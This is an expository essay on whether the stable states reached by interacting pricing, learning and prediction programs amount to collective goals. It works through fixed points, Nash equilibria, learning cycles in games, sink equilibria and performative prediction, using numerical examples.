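# Stable States of Interacting Automated Agents: Equilibrium or Collective Goal?

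## How interacting programs settle down, and why it can look like purpose

Automated agents are computer programs that act without a person approving each step. Shops use them to set prices, navigation services to choose routes, and banks to predict who will repay a loan. Language models, which are programs that produce text, now exchange messages with one another. When several agents respond to each other, the group often settles into a stable state. For example, prices stop moving, or traffic divides between two roads in the same proportion every morning. The group may reach that state from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance.

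People who pursue goals behave in much the same way. A gardener who wants a level lawn fills the hollows and shaves the humps, wherever they are. This similarity makes it easy to describe a stable group as if it had a goal. Whether that description is ever correct depends partly on what a stable state is, which mathematicians can describe in exact terms.

### Two repricing programs

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each leaves its price to a program. Once a day program A sets its price to 2 plus half of B's price the day before, and program B does the same with A's price:

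new A = 2 + ½ × old B
new B = 2 + ½ × old A

The *state* of this system is the pair of prices on a given day, which is enough to work out what happens next. The *dynamics* are the two rules, which turn each day's state into the next day's. If A starts at 10 and B at 0, the prices change as follows.

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's gap from 4 | B's gap from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | +6 | −4 |
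| 1 | 2 | 7 | −2 | +3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 3.75 | +0.375 | −0.25 |

The prices converge to (4, 4), although neither program contains the number 4. The prices stay constant only when A equals 2 plus half of B and B equals 2 plus half of A, and (4, 4) is the only pair that satisfies both rules.

A state that the dynamics leave unchanged is a *fixed point*. A system does not necessarily end up at a fixed point; a pencil balanced on its tip is at one, but a small disturbance topples it. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) defines the following terms for systems that change continuously, and the definitions carry over to systems that move in daily steps. A fixed point is *stable* if a system that starts close enough to it stays close, and *asymptotically stable*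 if the system also converges on it. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, on which all nearby starting points converge in this way. Its *basin of attraction* contains every starting state from which the system ends there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows towards the lowest point. In the pricing example, the basin of (4, 4) contains every possible pair of starting prices.

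Other rules give other patterns. Suppose A charges 6 if B's last price was above 4 and 2 otherwise, while B does the reverse, charging 2 if A's last price was above 4 and 6 otherwise. From any starting prices, the system immediately enters the loop (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 6), (6, 2), which repeats forever. This loop is a stable *limit cycle*, so the whole loop is the attractor even though the prices keep changing. Now suppose B copies A's rule, so that both charge 6 after a high price and 2 after a low one. If both prices start above 4, the system settles at (6, 6). If neither does, it settles at (2, 2). If only one does, the prices alternate daily between (2, 6) and (6, 2) forever. The system now has three attractors, each with its own basin, and the starting prices alone determine which one it reaches.

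Such patterns also occur outside toy rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, treats a group of agents as a dynamical system of this kind. The state consists of the agents' actions and their surroundings. If the agents learn, the state also includes their strategies, and the dynamics include the learning procedure. The survey's examples include automated bidders in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists designed these auctions so that the best policy for bidders is always to bid what the item is worth to them, yet the bidding programs can fail to converge on those values.

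### When prices run away instead

The last two columns of the table show why the shops' prices settle. Each program's gap from 4 is half of the other program's gap on the previous day. A disturbance to A's price therefore reaches B the next day at half its size and returns to A the day after at a quarter, so A's gap shrinks from 6 to 1.5 to 0.375.

The one-half in each rule is its slope, the amount that program's price moves for each unit the other's price moves. If A's slope is *m* and B's is *n*, every gap from the fixed point is multiplied by *m* × *n* over two days. The gaps shrink and the fixed point attracts if that product is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and the gaps grow if it is larger. For example, if both programs charged twice the other's last price minus 4, then (4, 4) would still be a fixed point, but prices starting at (5, 5) would move to (6, 6), (8, 8) and then (12,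 12).

Two booksellers on Amazon provided an example of the second case in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on fly development, on sale there. The cheaper was $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how he watched the page for days and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27 per cent. Ten rounds are enough to take bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million, where it stood when Eisen's laboratory first looked, to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

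Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, with the markup covering the cost of getting the book elsewhere. Neither aim required pricing a textbook at $23 million. The prices rose because of how the rules interacted, and they kept rising until profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

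The shops that converge on (4, 4) differ from the two sellers only in the numbers in their rules, and few people would say that the sellers were jointly *pursuing* an infinite price. This is a reason to be wary of reading a purpose into the convergence, but it does not settle the matter. A thermostat with a faulty setting can also send the temperature out of control, and people still describe a working one as keeping the room at 20 degrees.

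### Games and best responses

The programs described so far follow rules but have no interests. Game theory represents interests as payoffs. A *game* consists of players, the strategies each can choose, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

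The pricing example becomes a game once the shops have customers. Suppose each shop's daily sales, in units, equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and the goods cost nothing to supply. Shop A then earns A × (4 − A + B), which is greatest when A equals 2 plus half of B. Program A follows this rule, so each program is making a best response to the other's last price. At (4, 4) each shop sells 4 units and earns 16. If one shop alone changed its price, it would earn 15 either by selling 3 units at 5 or by selling 5 units at 3. So (4, 4) is a Nash equilibrium. The University of Toronto's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* locates the equilibrium on a graph, at the point where the two best-response lines cross.

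Either shop would pick a different state. If both charged 6, each would still sell 4 units and earn 24. But a shop whose rival charges 6 can earn 25 by cutting its own price to 5, which leaves the rival with 18.

The French economist Augustin Cournot described how competitors settle into an equilibrium in 1838, more than a century before the mathematician John Nash gave the general definition. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who supply one market, each adjusting output to the other's. If one of them strays from the equilibrium by mistake, a series of reactions "constantly declining in amplitude" brings it back. But if they depart slightly from the output that would pay both of them best, their reactions carry them further away from it, and Cournot concluded that only a formal agreement could keep them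 there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that learning programs have since kept prices high without one.

Cournot's argument combines two distinct ideas. A state is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by deviating from it alone, and an attractor if the dynamics carry the system toward it from nearby states. In the pricing example, the same state is a Nash equilibrium because the rules are best responses, and an attractor because the product of their slopes is a quarter. Under a different way of adjusting prices, the payoffs and therefore the Nash equilibrium could stay the same while prices never came near it.

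### Moving the state and changing the rules

Someone could interfere with this system in two ways. The first is a *displacement*, which moves the state but leaves the dynamics as they were. For example, someone could set the price in program A's shop to 9 for one day and leave both rules running. The prices would go from (9, 4) to (4, 6.5), (5.25, 4) and (4, 4.625), and so back towards (4, 4). The second is a *change of dynamics*, which alters the rules, parameters, constraints or members of the system. A legal cap on prices would be one example, and editing program A to add 3 instead of 2 would be another. After that edit, (4, 4) would no longer be a resting point, and the prices would settle at about 5.33 for A and 4.67 for B.

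Ecologists make the same distinction when they study lakes and fisheries. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, picture the system as a ball on a landscape of valleys, where one can either push the ball or reshape the landscape. A valley's steepness determines how quickly the ball returns after a small push, and its width determines how hard a push it takes to send the ball into the next valley, but the push itself changes neither. A fish stock with two stable sizes will recover from a modest catch but not from one that takes it below the threshold between them, though the landscape is the same in both cases.

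The end of the Amazon affair shows why the difference matters. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. If profnath had only entered a new price and left its rule running, that would have been a displacement, and at one round a day the book would have been back above $23 million in just over seven weeks. To end the climb permanently, at least one of the sellers had to change its rule.

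What counts as a change of dynamics depends partly on the time span considered. Beisner and colleagues point out that fishing pressure is a fixed parameter if fleets ignore the size of the stock, but part of the state if they respond to it quickly. Likewise, if a manager revises the "2" in program A every month based on profits, it is a constant over a few days but a variable over a few years. A claim that a group "returns" after an intervention therefore needs to specify which quantities could change in response.

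Proverbio and colleagues distinguish stability from *robustness*, which in control theory means that a property persists when the system's parameters vary. The two shops' tendency to settle somewhere is robust, because it survives any change to the constants and any change to the slopes that keeps their product below 1. Their tendency to settle at 4 is not robust, because almost any edit to either rule changes where they settle.

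### A member's goal and a group's goal

Each shop in the example aims to earn as much as it can. A *collective goal* would belong to the group as a whole, beyond the goals of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* illustrates the idea with termites. It may be unreasonable to think of a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but that goal could predict the colony's behaviour very well. The survey follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals wherever doing so is useful for prediction. It gives a hypothetical example of moderation programs on a social network that together push users' politics in one direction, though each one only filters content or increases engagement. It also cites a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that builds large structures with no central control, but in early 2025 it reported no known example of collective agency among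 advanced AI agents.

Watching the prices recover can't show whether the two shops are pursuing a goal together. They might seem to meet Dennett's standard, because "The pair is trying to reach (4, 4)" is a short description that correctly predicts that the prices will return from any displacement. But the two pricing rules predict the same return without mentioning trying. The two descriptions predict different things if someone edits program A to add 3. Under the rules, the prices will drift to a new resting place and stay there, whereas a group that was trying to reach 4 would do something to get back to it, perhaps by having program B charge less than its old rule dictates.

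What else must be true of a group that reliably returns to a state before it counts as pursuing that state, and what would an observer predict differently if it did? The answers matter for AI risk because a harmful outcome could persist among many interacting systems even if neither the individual systems nor the group wanted it. If the outcome is only an equilibrium, changing the rules or incentives that produce it may be enough to end it, but a group that pursued the outcome could be expected to work around such a change.

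## Nash equilibria are not always where learning agents end up

The two shops' prices settle at their Nash equilibrium, but learning agents do not always end up at one. A Nash equilibrium depends only on incentives, and a small change in how the pricing programs adjust can stop prices from settling there. Suppose each program overcorrects, moving its price twice as far as its best response requires. If A charges 5 and B charges 3, A's best response is 3.5, which is 1.5 below its current price, so it cuts its price by 3 and charges 2. B's best response is 4.5, so it adds 3 and charges 6. The next day's prices are 8 and 0, and after that A's rule gives a negative price. The customers and the profit from each pair of prices have not changed, so (4, 4) is still the Nash equilibrium, but the difference between the two prices now doubles every day, moving them further from it.

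Nobody would install such a clumsy program on purpose, but rules that learn sensibly from their payoffs can also miss the equilibrium. For some games, no rule in a very broad class can do everything one might want.

### Going round in rock-paper-scissors

In many games a player does best to be unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* gives each available move a probability, and a *pure* strategy always makes the same move. The *replicator dynamic* describes how such a mix changes as the player learns:

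rate of change of a move's probability = its probability × (its payoff − the player's average payoff)

Under the replicator equation, moves that earn more than the average become more common, and moves that earn less become rarer. The equation comes from evolutionary biology, where each probability is the share of a population that behaves in a particular way. A standard learning algorithm called multiplicative weights approaches the same equation as its steps become very small, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) explain in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

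Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose two programs start with the same mix, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. They face identical situations, so their mixes stay identical and each earns 0 on average. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its payoff is *s* − *p*. The replicator dynamic therefore becomes:

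rate of change of *r* = *r* × (*s* − *p*)
rate of change of *p* = *p* × (*r* − *s*)
rate of change of *s* = *s* × (*p* − *r*)

If both programs start by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, they shift from scissors to paper, because paper beats rock and scissors loses to it. Once paper is common, they play less rock and more scissors. Then they return to rock, and the cycle repeats.

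The programs never reach the equilibrium. The three brackets in the equations add up to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. It starts at 1/32, but at the equilibrium it is 1/27. The programs travel round a closed loop on which each move's probability swings between about 19 and 50 per cent. If someone moves them off this loop, they follow the loop that passes through their new mix and do not return to the old one. So neither the equilibrium nor any of the loops around it is an attractor.

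Yet the average frequencies of the moves match the equilibrium. Over one full loop, rock's probability returns to its starting value, so its proportional growth rate, *s* − *p*, must average zero. Scissors and paper are therefore equally common on average, and the same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each move averages a third. Someone who saw only monthly totals would conclude that the programs had learned the equilibrium, but a record of individual rounds would show ties in more than a third of them, because both programs favour the same move at the same time.

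Many convergence results in this field concern the average of play over time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists learning rules whose averages behave well while play itself diverges, cycles or becomes chaotic. Even the average can fail to settle. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with three moves per player in which *fictitious play*, where each player makes the best response to the opponent's record so far, cycles forever through six combinations of moves. The time spent at each combination grows geometrically from one lap to the next, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) note in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. Each lap is therefore long enough, relative to all earlier play, to keep the running average moving.

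Rock-paper-scissors is typical of games in which players have to randomise. The replicator dynamic belongs to a family of rules called *follow the regularised leader*. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what every move would have scored and favours the moves with high totals, with a penalty that smooths out changes. In the long run, such a player does at least as well on average as it would have done by sticking to any single move. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) cites earlier results showing that a point attracts play under these rules only if it is a *strict* Nash equilibrium, where any player that switched alone would do worse. A player has no reason to randomise unless several moves do equally well, so an equilibrium that involves randomising is never strict and never attracts play under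 these rules.

### Chain recurrence

A better learning rule might always find an equilibrium. Testing this requires a description of where a system can end up that covers fixed points, cycles and chaos. The mathematician Charles Conley supplied one in the 1970s. A state is *chain recurrent* if the system can return to it with the help of occasional jumps, however small those jumps have to be. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps to rounding errors that an adversary manipulates to make a computation appear to go in circles.

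In rock-paper-scissors every mix is chain recurrent, because the programs return to it without any nudges. In the original pricing example only (4, 4) is chain recurrent. Prices that start at (5, 5) fall to (4.5, 4.5) in a day, and daily nudges of less than half a unit can never bring them back. Conley proved that the states of every system of this kind divide into chain recurrent states and states that the system only passes through, while some quantity keeps falling. The chain recurrent states are therefore the candidates for long-run behaviour. Milionis and colleagues say that a learning rule converges to a game's equilibria if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria.

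### A game whose equilibria form a ring

They prove that for some games no such rule exists. The theorem covers every rule that is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the players' current mixes alone determine their next step, and continuous, meaning that a slightly different mix leads to a slightly different next step. It holds whether or not the players are selfish or sensible, and even if they know each other's payoffs and have unlimited computing power.

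The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986. In each cell of the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top and Left together form a Nash equilibrium. When the row player plays Top, the column player earns 1 from either Left or Right, so it can gradually shift its probability from Left to Right without changing its payoff, and every mix on the way is also an equilibrium. When the column player plays Right, the row player earns −1 from either Top or Middle, so it can then shift from Top to Middle. Four more such shifts lead through Middle and Centre, Bottom and Centre, and Bottom and Left, then back to Top and Left, so the equilibria form a closed ring with six sides.

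The space of all possible mixes, by contrast, is solid and has no holes. A sheet can be stretched across the ring, like a soap film across a wire loop, and the learning rule then moves every point of the sheet. Because the rule is continuous, it can bend and stretch the sheet but cannot tear it. If the rule brought every point close to the ring by some common deadline, the whole sheet would have to fit inside a thin tube around the ring, with its edge still running once round, which is impossible without a tear. So if the ring attracts the states near it, some states elsewhere never reach it. Milionis and colleagues prove this with the Conley index, an algebraic invariant that differs between a ring and a solid. They also show that any such rule that can be run backwards in time as well as forwards, such as the replicator dynamic, must have a resting point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

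The ring depends on exact ties between payoffs, so a tiny change to the table would break it. Such changes have less effect on approximate equilibria. In an *ε-approximate* equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching alone. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the approximate equilibria of this game form a thickened ring, whose hole stays open for ε up to at least 0.09 and has closed by 0.12. While the hole is open, the same argument shows that no rule can have exactly the approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent states. Changing all 18 payoffs by amounts much smaller than ε does not close the hole, so this version of the theorem holds for a whole region of games.

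### Ways round the theorem

In 2006, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a rule that reaches approximate equilibria almost surely. The theorem does not apply to this rule because it is randomised.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that respond to the history of play, but adding memory may not be enough to solve the problem. A program's memory can be treated as part of its state, which makes the rule memoryless in a larger space. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, use this to extend the result to many learning methods with finite memory, including those that build up momentum. The target is the set of *local* equilibria, where no player's payoff begins to rise as it slightly changes its own choice. In their example, two players with opposed interests each pick a point in a cube, and the second player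 always does best by copying the first. The local equilibria are the cases where both players pick the cube's centre, or the same point on a ring made of six of its edges. No continuous, deterministic method that stays put at every local equilibrium can also make the whole set a stable attractor for all starting points, unless it uses its memory to change the shape of the target. The result also doesn't cover methods that jump discontinuously or head for one chosen equilibrium.

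Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that players in any game, including the one with the ring, can reach an equilibrium by picking it in advance and moving straight towards it from wherever they are. So the 2022 theorem does not show that some trajectory must always miss the equilibria. The result depends on using a game with unusual ties and requiring convergence to the entire ring at a uniform pace. Papadimitriou and Piliouras, who wrote this correction with Biggar, also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

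The straight-line rule is impractical because the players must know the equilibrium before they start. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for these problems. Biggar and colleagues prove that if players could efficiently compute even a single step of the rule in every game, then P = PPAD, meaning that such a method would exist. For a second, more elaborate family of rules, efficient steps would imply NP = RP, so fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. They also show that for any rule with an efficiently computable measure of progress towards equilibrium, efficient steps would imply that PPAD equals CLS, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

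No one yet knows whether some other rule with efficient steps always reaches an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a rule could exist only if P = PPAD. The known difficulty of finding equilibria does not settle the question, because a rule could take easy steps and still need an enormous number of them.

Real programs also usually lack information about their rivals' payoffs. A shop's pricing program, for example, rarely has data on a competitor's profits. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that when players see only their own payoffs and the history of play, no deterministic rule in a broad class is certain to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

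### Following the arrows

If equilibria don't reliably predict where learning leads, one candidate to replace them is the *preference graph*, which Biggar and Shames (2025) survey in *Preference graphs*. It has a point for every combination of pure strategies. An arrow joins two combinations that differ in only one player's strategy, and points to the one that player prefers.

Suppose three shops each send out one advertisement a day, in the morning (M) or the evening (E). Shop A earns an extra 1 if it advertises at a different time from B, shop B if it differs from C, and shop C if it differs from A. Writing the choices in the order A, B, C gives this graph:

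```
   MMM  (arrows to MME, MEM and EMM)

   MME ---> EME ---> EMM
    ^                 |
    |                 v
   MEE <--- MEM <--- EEM

   EEE  (arrows to EEM, EME and MEE)
```

At MME, for example, A and B clash, so A would gain by moving to the evening. That leads to EME, where C clashes with A and would gain by moving to the morning. At each of the six combinations in the loop, exactly one shop would gain by moving, and its move leads to the next combination, so no arrow leaves the loop.

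A set of combinations is a *sink equilibrium* if following the arrows can lead from any member to any other but never out of the set. The simplest case is a strict Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which is a single combination with no outgoing arrows. Every game has a sink equilibrium, though not always one of this simple kind. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find sink equilibria from a full table of payoffs in time nearly proportional to the table's size. For games with many players, where a compact description replaces the table, the task can be PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method would exist only if P = PSPACE.

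The advertising game has one Nash equilibrium, in which every shop chooses morning or evening with equal probability. This equilibrium is a fixed point of the replicator dynamic, and the shops reach it if all three start with the same probability of choosing morning. From almost any other start, they spiral outwards towards the six-step loop, staying near each combination for a while before moving to the next. A small disturbance to one shop is therefore enough to move all three away from the equilibrium permanently.

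The shops are better off on the loop. At every stop two of the three avoid a clash, so the three shops earn a total of 2, compared with an average of 1.5 at the equilibrium. J. S. Jordan introduced a game with this structure in 1993, and later researchers found versions in which the players earn arbitrarily more on the loop than at the equilibrium. This makes it harder to argue that the shops are aiming for the equilibrium and that the cycling is a failure to reach it.

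### Which sink equilibria attract

Biggar and Shames had proved by 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one, which would have made long-run behaviour easy to read off the graph. In 2025 Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that they do not always match. The graph's arrows show what happens when one player changes strategy at a time, but learning players change together. Suppose two players are at a combination where each would gain by switching alone, and either switch would keep them inside the sink equilibrium. If both begin to switch at once, they will sometimes play the combination in which both have switched, which may lie outside it. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such an exit point a *local source*. They constructed games in which trajectories leave one sink equilibrium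 and end up in another, so that two sink equilibria share a single attractor.

Where learning agents end up can depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Abbadi and colleagues drew four games that have identical arrows and differ in a single payoff, yet learning leads to different places. They also found a three-player game, with two moves per player, whose only sink equilibrium smaller than the whole game is unstable under every follow-the-regularised-leader rule they studied.

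They then gave a test that restores the link in many cases. For each combination inside the set and each one outside it, the test adds up what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of the outside combination. A sink equilibrium is an attractor under the replicator dynamic if this total is never positive. In the advertising game, from MME towards EEE, A would gain 1 by switching to the evening, B would lose 1, and C is already there, so the total is 0. From MME towards MMM, only C has to switch, and it would lose 1, so the total is -1. The other stops on the loop give the same totals, so the loop is an attractor.

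Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in 2026 that a loop like this one, a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle, is always an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the exact payoffs and however many players there are. They also gave a test that a computer can run quickly to check whether any given cycle is stable. The test tracks the players' accumulated payoffs over one lap of the cycle, assuming that each player always plays the move with the highest total so far. Each lap multiplies these totals by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if repeated laps drive the totals towards one fixed set of proportions, growing by a constant factor above 1 each time, and if players with totals in those proportions would keep following the cycle. The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, even though it adjusts play much more smoothly. This suggests that stable cycling depends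 more on the game than on the details of the learning rule. Nobody yet knows whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle.

### Equilibria as candidates for a goal

If a group of learning programs has a goal, the group should at least tend towards it. The Nash equilibrium of the advertising game fails this test, because the shops almost never reach it and do not return to it when disturbed. We can therefore rule it out as their goal without asking about purpose. The six-step loop is a better candidate, provided that a repeating pattern can be a goal at all.

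A Nash equilibrium is therefore a candidate for a group's goal only if someone has shown that the group's own dynamics lead to it. The original pricing programs meet that condition. When the rules are unknown, as they usually are with commercial software, the evidence has to come from the record of play, including what happens after a disturbance. Average play is not enough, because the rock-paper-scissors programs never reach their equilibrium even though their average play matches it exactly.

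## Prediction models retrained on data they have changed

Observers usually have to guess both the rules and the aims of commercial pricing software. A prediction model is easier to examine because its code contains an explicit objective. It can also form a feedback loop with the people it makes predictions about. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When a navigation service recommends a clear road, drivers take it and the road becomes congested.

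In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologise" is performing an apology, not describing one. When a model no longer fits its data, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. This often leads to a stable state, which an observer can compare with the state that would best serve the model's objective.

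### A stocking program that affects demand

Suppose a program decides how much of a product a shop should stock. It chooses an amount θ, customers then want an amount z, and training makes the following *loss* as low as possible:

loss = θ²/2 − θz

The first term is a cost that rises ever faster as the stock grows, and the second is a benefit that grows with both stock and demand. Full shelves attract customers, so average demand depends on the stock:

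average z = 1 + εθ

The number ε measures how strongly the program influences its own data. A rule like this one is called a *distribution map* because it links each possible model to the data that its use produces. A distribution map generally gives a whole distribution of features and outcomes, but the loss here depends only on average demand.

Once a month the shop *retrains* the program, which means that it adopts the θ that would have had the lowest loss on the previous month's demand. For a fixed average z, that θ is equal to z, so the dynamics are:

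new θ = 1 + ε × old θ

With ε = 0.25 and an empty shelf at the start, the stock goes from 0 to 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, and settles at 4/3. At that level average demand is also 4/3, so retraining changes nothing. This is a *performatively stable point*, meaning the model is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss when its effect on the data is included. Substituting the demand rule into the loss gives θ²/4 − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss there is −1, compared with −8/9 at the stable point, so retraining settles on a model that does not minimize this loss.

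It will even move away from the optimum. If the shop starts with a stock of 2, retraining has the following effect.

| Month | Stock | Average demand | Loss on last month's data | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | – | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.375 | −1.125 | −0.938 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.344 | −0.945 | −0.902 |
| 3 | 1.344 | 1.336 | −0.903 | −0.892 |

Each new stock level lowers the loss calculated on last month's data, but once the shop adopts it, demand falls and the loss is higher than before.

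### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the model's influence is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move. If two models differ by an amount d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The theorem measures that difference by the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of probability into the other.
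- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, to at most β per unit.
- The *strong convexity* γ describes how sharply the loss curves. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

If two otherwise identical shops have models that differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. The best model is the one where the slope is zero. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit, a change of βεd in the slope moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the difference between the two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*, meaning that any two starting models get closer every round, so all starting models converge to the same model.

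In the stocking example, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the factor is ε. With ε = 0.25, the gap between the stock and 4/3 shrinks to a quarter of its size each month, from 4/3 to 1/3 to 1/12. The factor determines how quickly the gap shrinks, as the product of the slopes does in the two-shop pricing example.

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining on 18,357 real credit records and simulated how applicants would respond. Each applicant changed three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default, and ε set the size of the changes. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A more gradual method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round, also converged for small ε, although no value they tried met their theorem's condition for it. Systems outside the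 theorem's conditions may therefore still settle, but without its guarantee.

### When the influence is too strong

If ε is 2, the shop's stock goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and then 15. There is still a fixed point at −1, but a shop cannot hold negative stock, and retraining moves every other starting level further from −1. If ε is 1, the stock rises by 1 every month and there is no fixed point.

The influence can also be negative, for example if customers prefer products that look scarce. With ε = −1, the rule becomes new θ = 1 − old θ. If θ starts at 0, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and if it starts at 0.2, it alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. As with the loops in rock-paper-scissors, neither the fixed point at ½ nor any of the cycles around it is an attractor.

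Retraining on all past months, instead of only the latest, makes stock and demand settle at ½. From a stock of 0, demand is 1, so the next stock is 1 and demand falls to 0. The average demand so far is then ½, so the next stock is ½, and both stock and demand stay there. Retraining on only the latest month has the same stable point but does not lead to it.

Sometimes there is no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome flips when the prediction θ crosses a threshold. θ can be read as the predicted chance that a road will be jammed. If θ is ½ or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, and if θ is below ½, they fill it. The loss is the squared error of the forecast. Wherever the forecast starts, retraining on the previous day's traffic makes it alternate between 0 and 1, so this loop is an attractor. It is also the worst possible pattern of forecasts, with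 a loss of 1 every day, while a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼.

### Settling at the worst point

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable points lie close to optimal ones if the model's influence on the data is weak and the loss does not depend too steeply on the data. When those conditions fail, retraining can converge to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an example that amounts to the stocking program with no base demand, so that z = εθ.

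Suppose ε is 0.75. The loss, counting the program's influence, is then −θ²/4, so a larger stock is always better. But demand is only three-quarters of the stock, and retraining cuts the stock to match. A shop that starts with 4 units goes to 3, then 2.25, and so on toward zero. Its loss rises from −4 toward 0, the highest value it can take. The condition for convergence holds throughout, since 0.75 is less than 1. In this example, the same thing happens whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas are approved of there but may not hold up outside it.

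Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability concerns a single model, so one can deploy it, collect the data and see whether retraining changes it. Confirming an optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that the data from one deployment generally contain no information about how other models would perform on their own data.

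### No goal, or the goal of a blind learner

On one view, the stable point of 4/3 is not a goal of the stocking program. The loss is the only thing in the program that could count as its objective, and 4/3 does not minimise it. In the example with no base demand, the process converges to the worst state by that objective. On this view, the program reaches 4/3 only because of its update rule, much as the two pricing programs reach (4, 4).

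The other answer is that 4/3 is the goal of a learner that doesn't account for its own influence on demand. Such a learner treats demand as fixed and looks for the best stock given that demand. Every retraining is an improvement by its own standard, and 4/3 is the only stock it can't improve on. Similarly, a shopkeeper who matches the stock to last month's sales, without realising that full shelves attract customers, has a goal but is wrong about demand.

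Watching the program's behaviour can't settle the matter. Suppose another program has the loss (θ − z)²/2, half the squared gap between stock and demand. The best θ for a given month's data is again the average demand, so this program retrains in the same way. But for this program 4/3 is optimal, because stock and average demand are equal there. The same sequence of stock levels is therefore a success under one loss and a failure under the other. "It is trying to match stock to demand" predicts what both programs do, but it describes the objective of only the squared-gap program. The blind-learner reading keeps the idea of a goal only by replacing the objective in the code with a different one.

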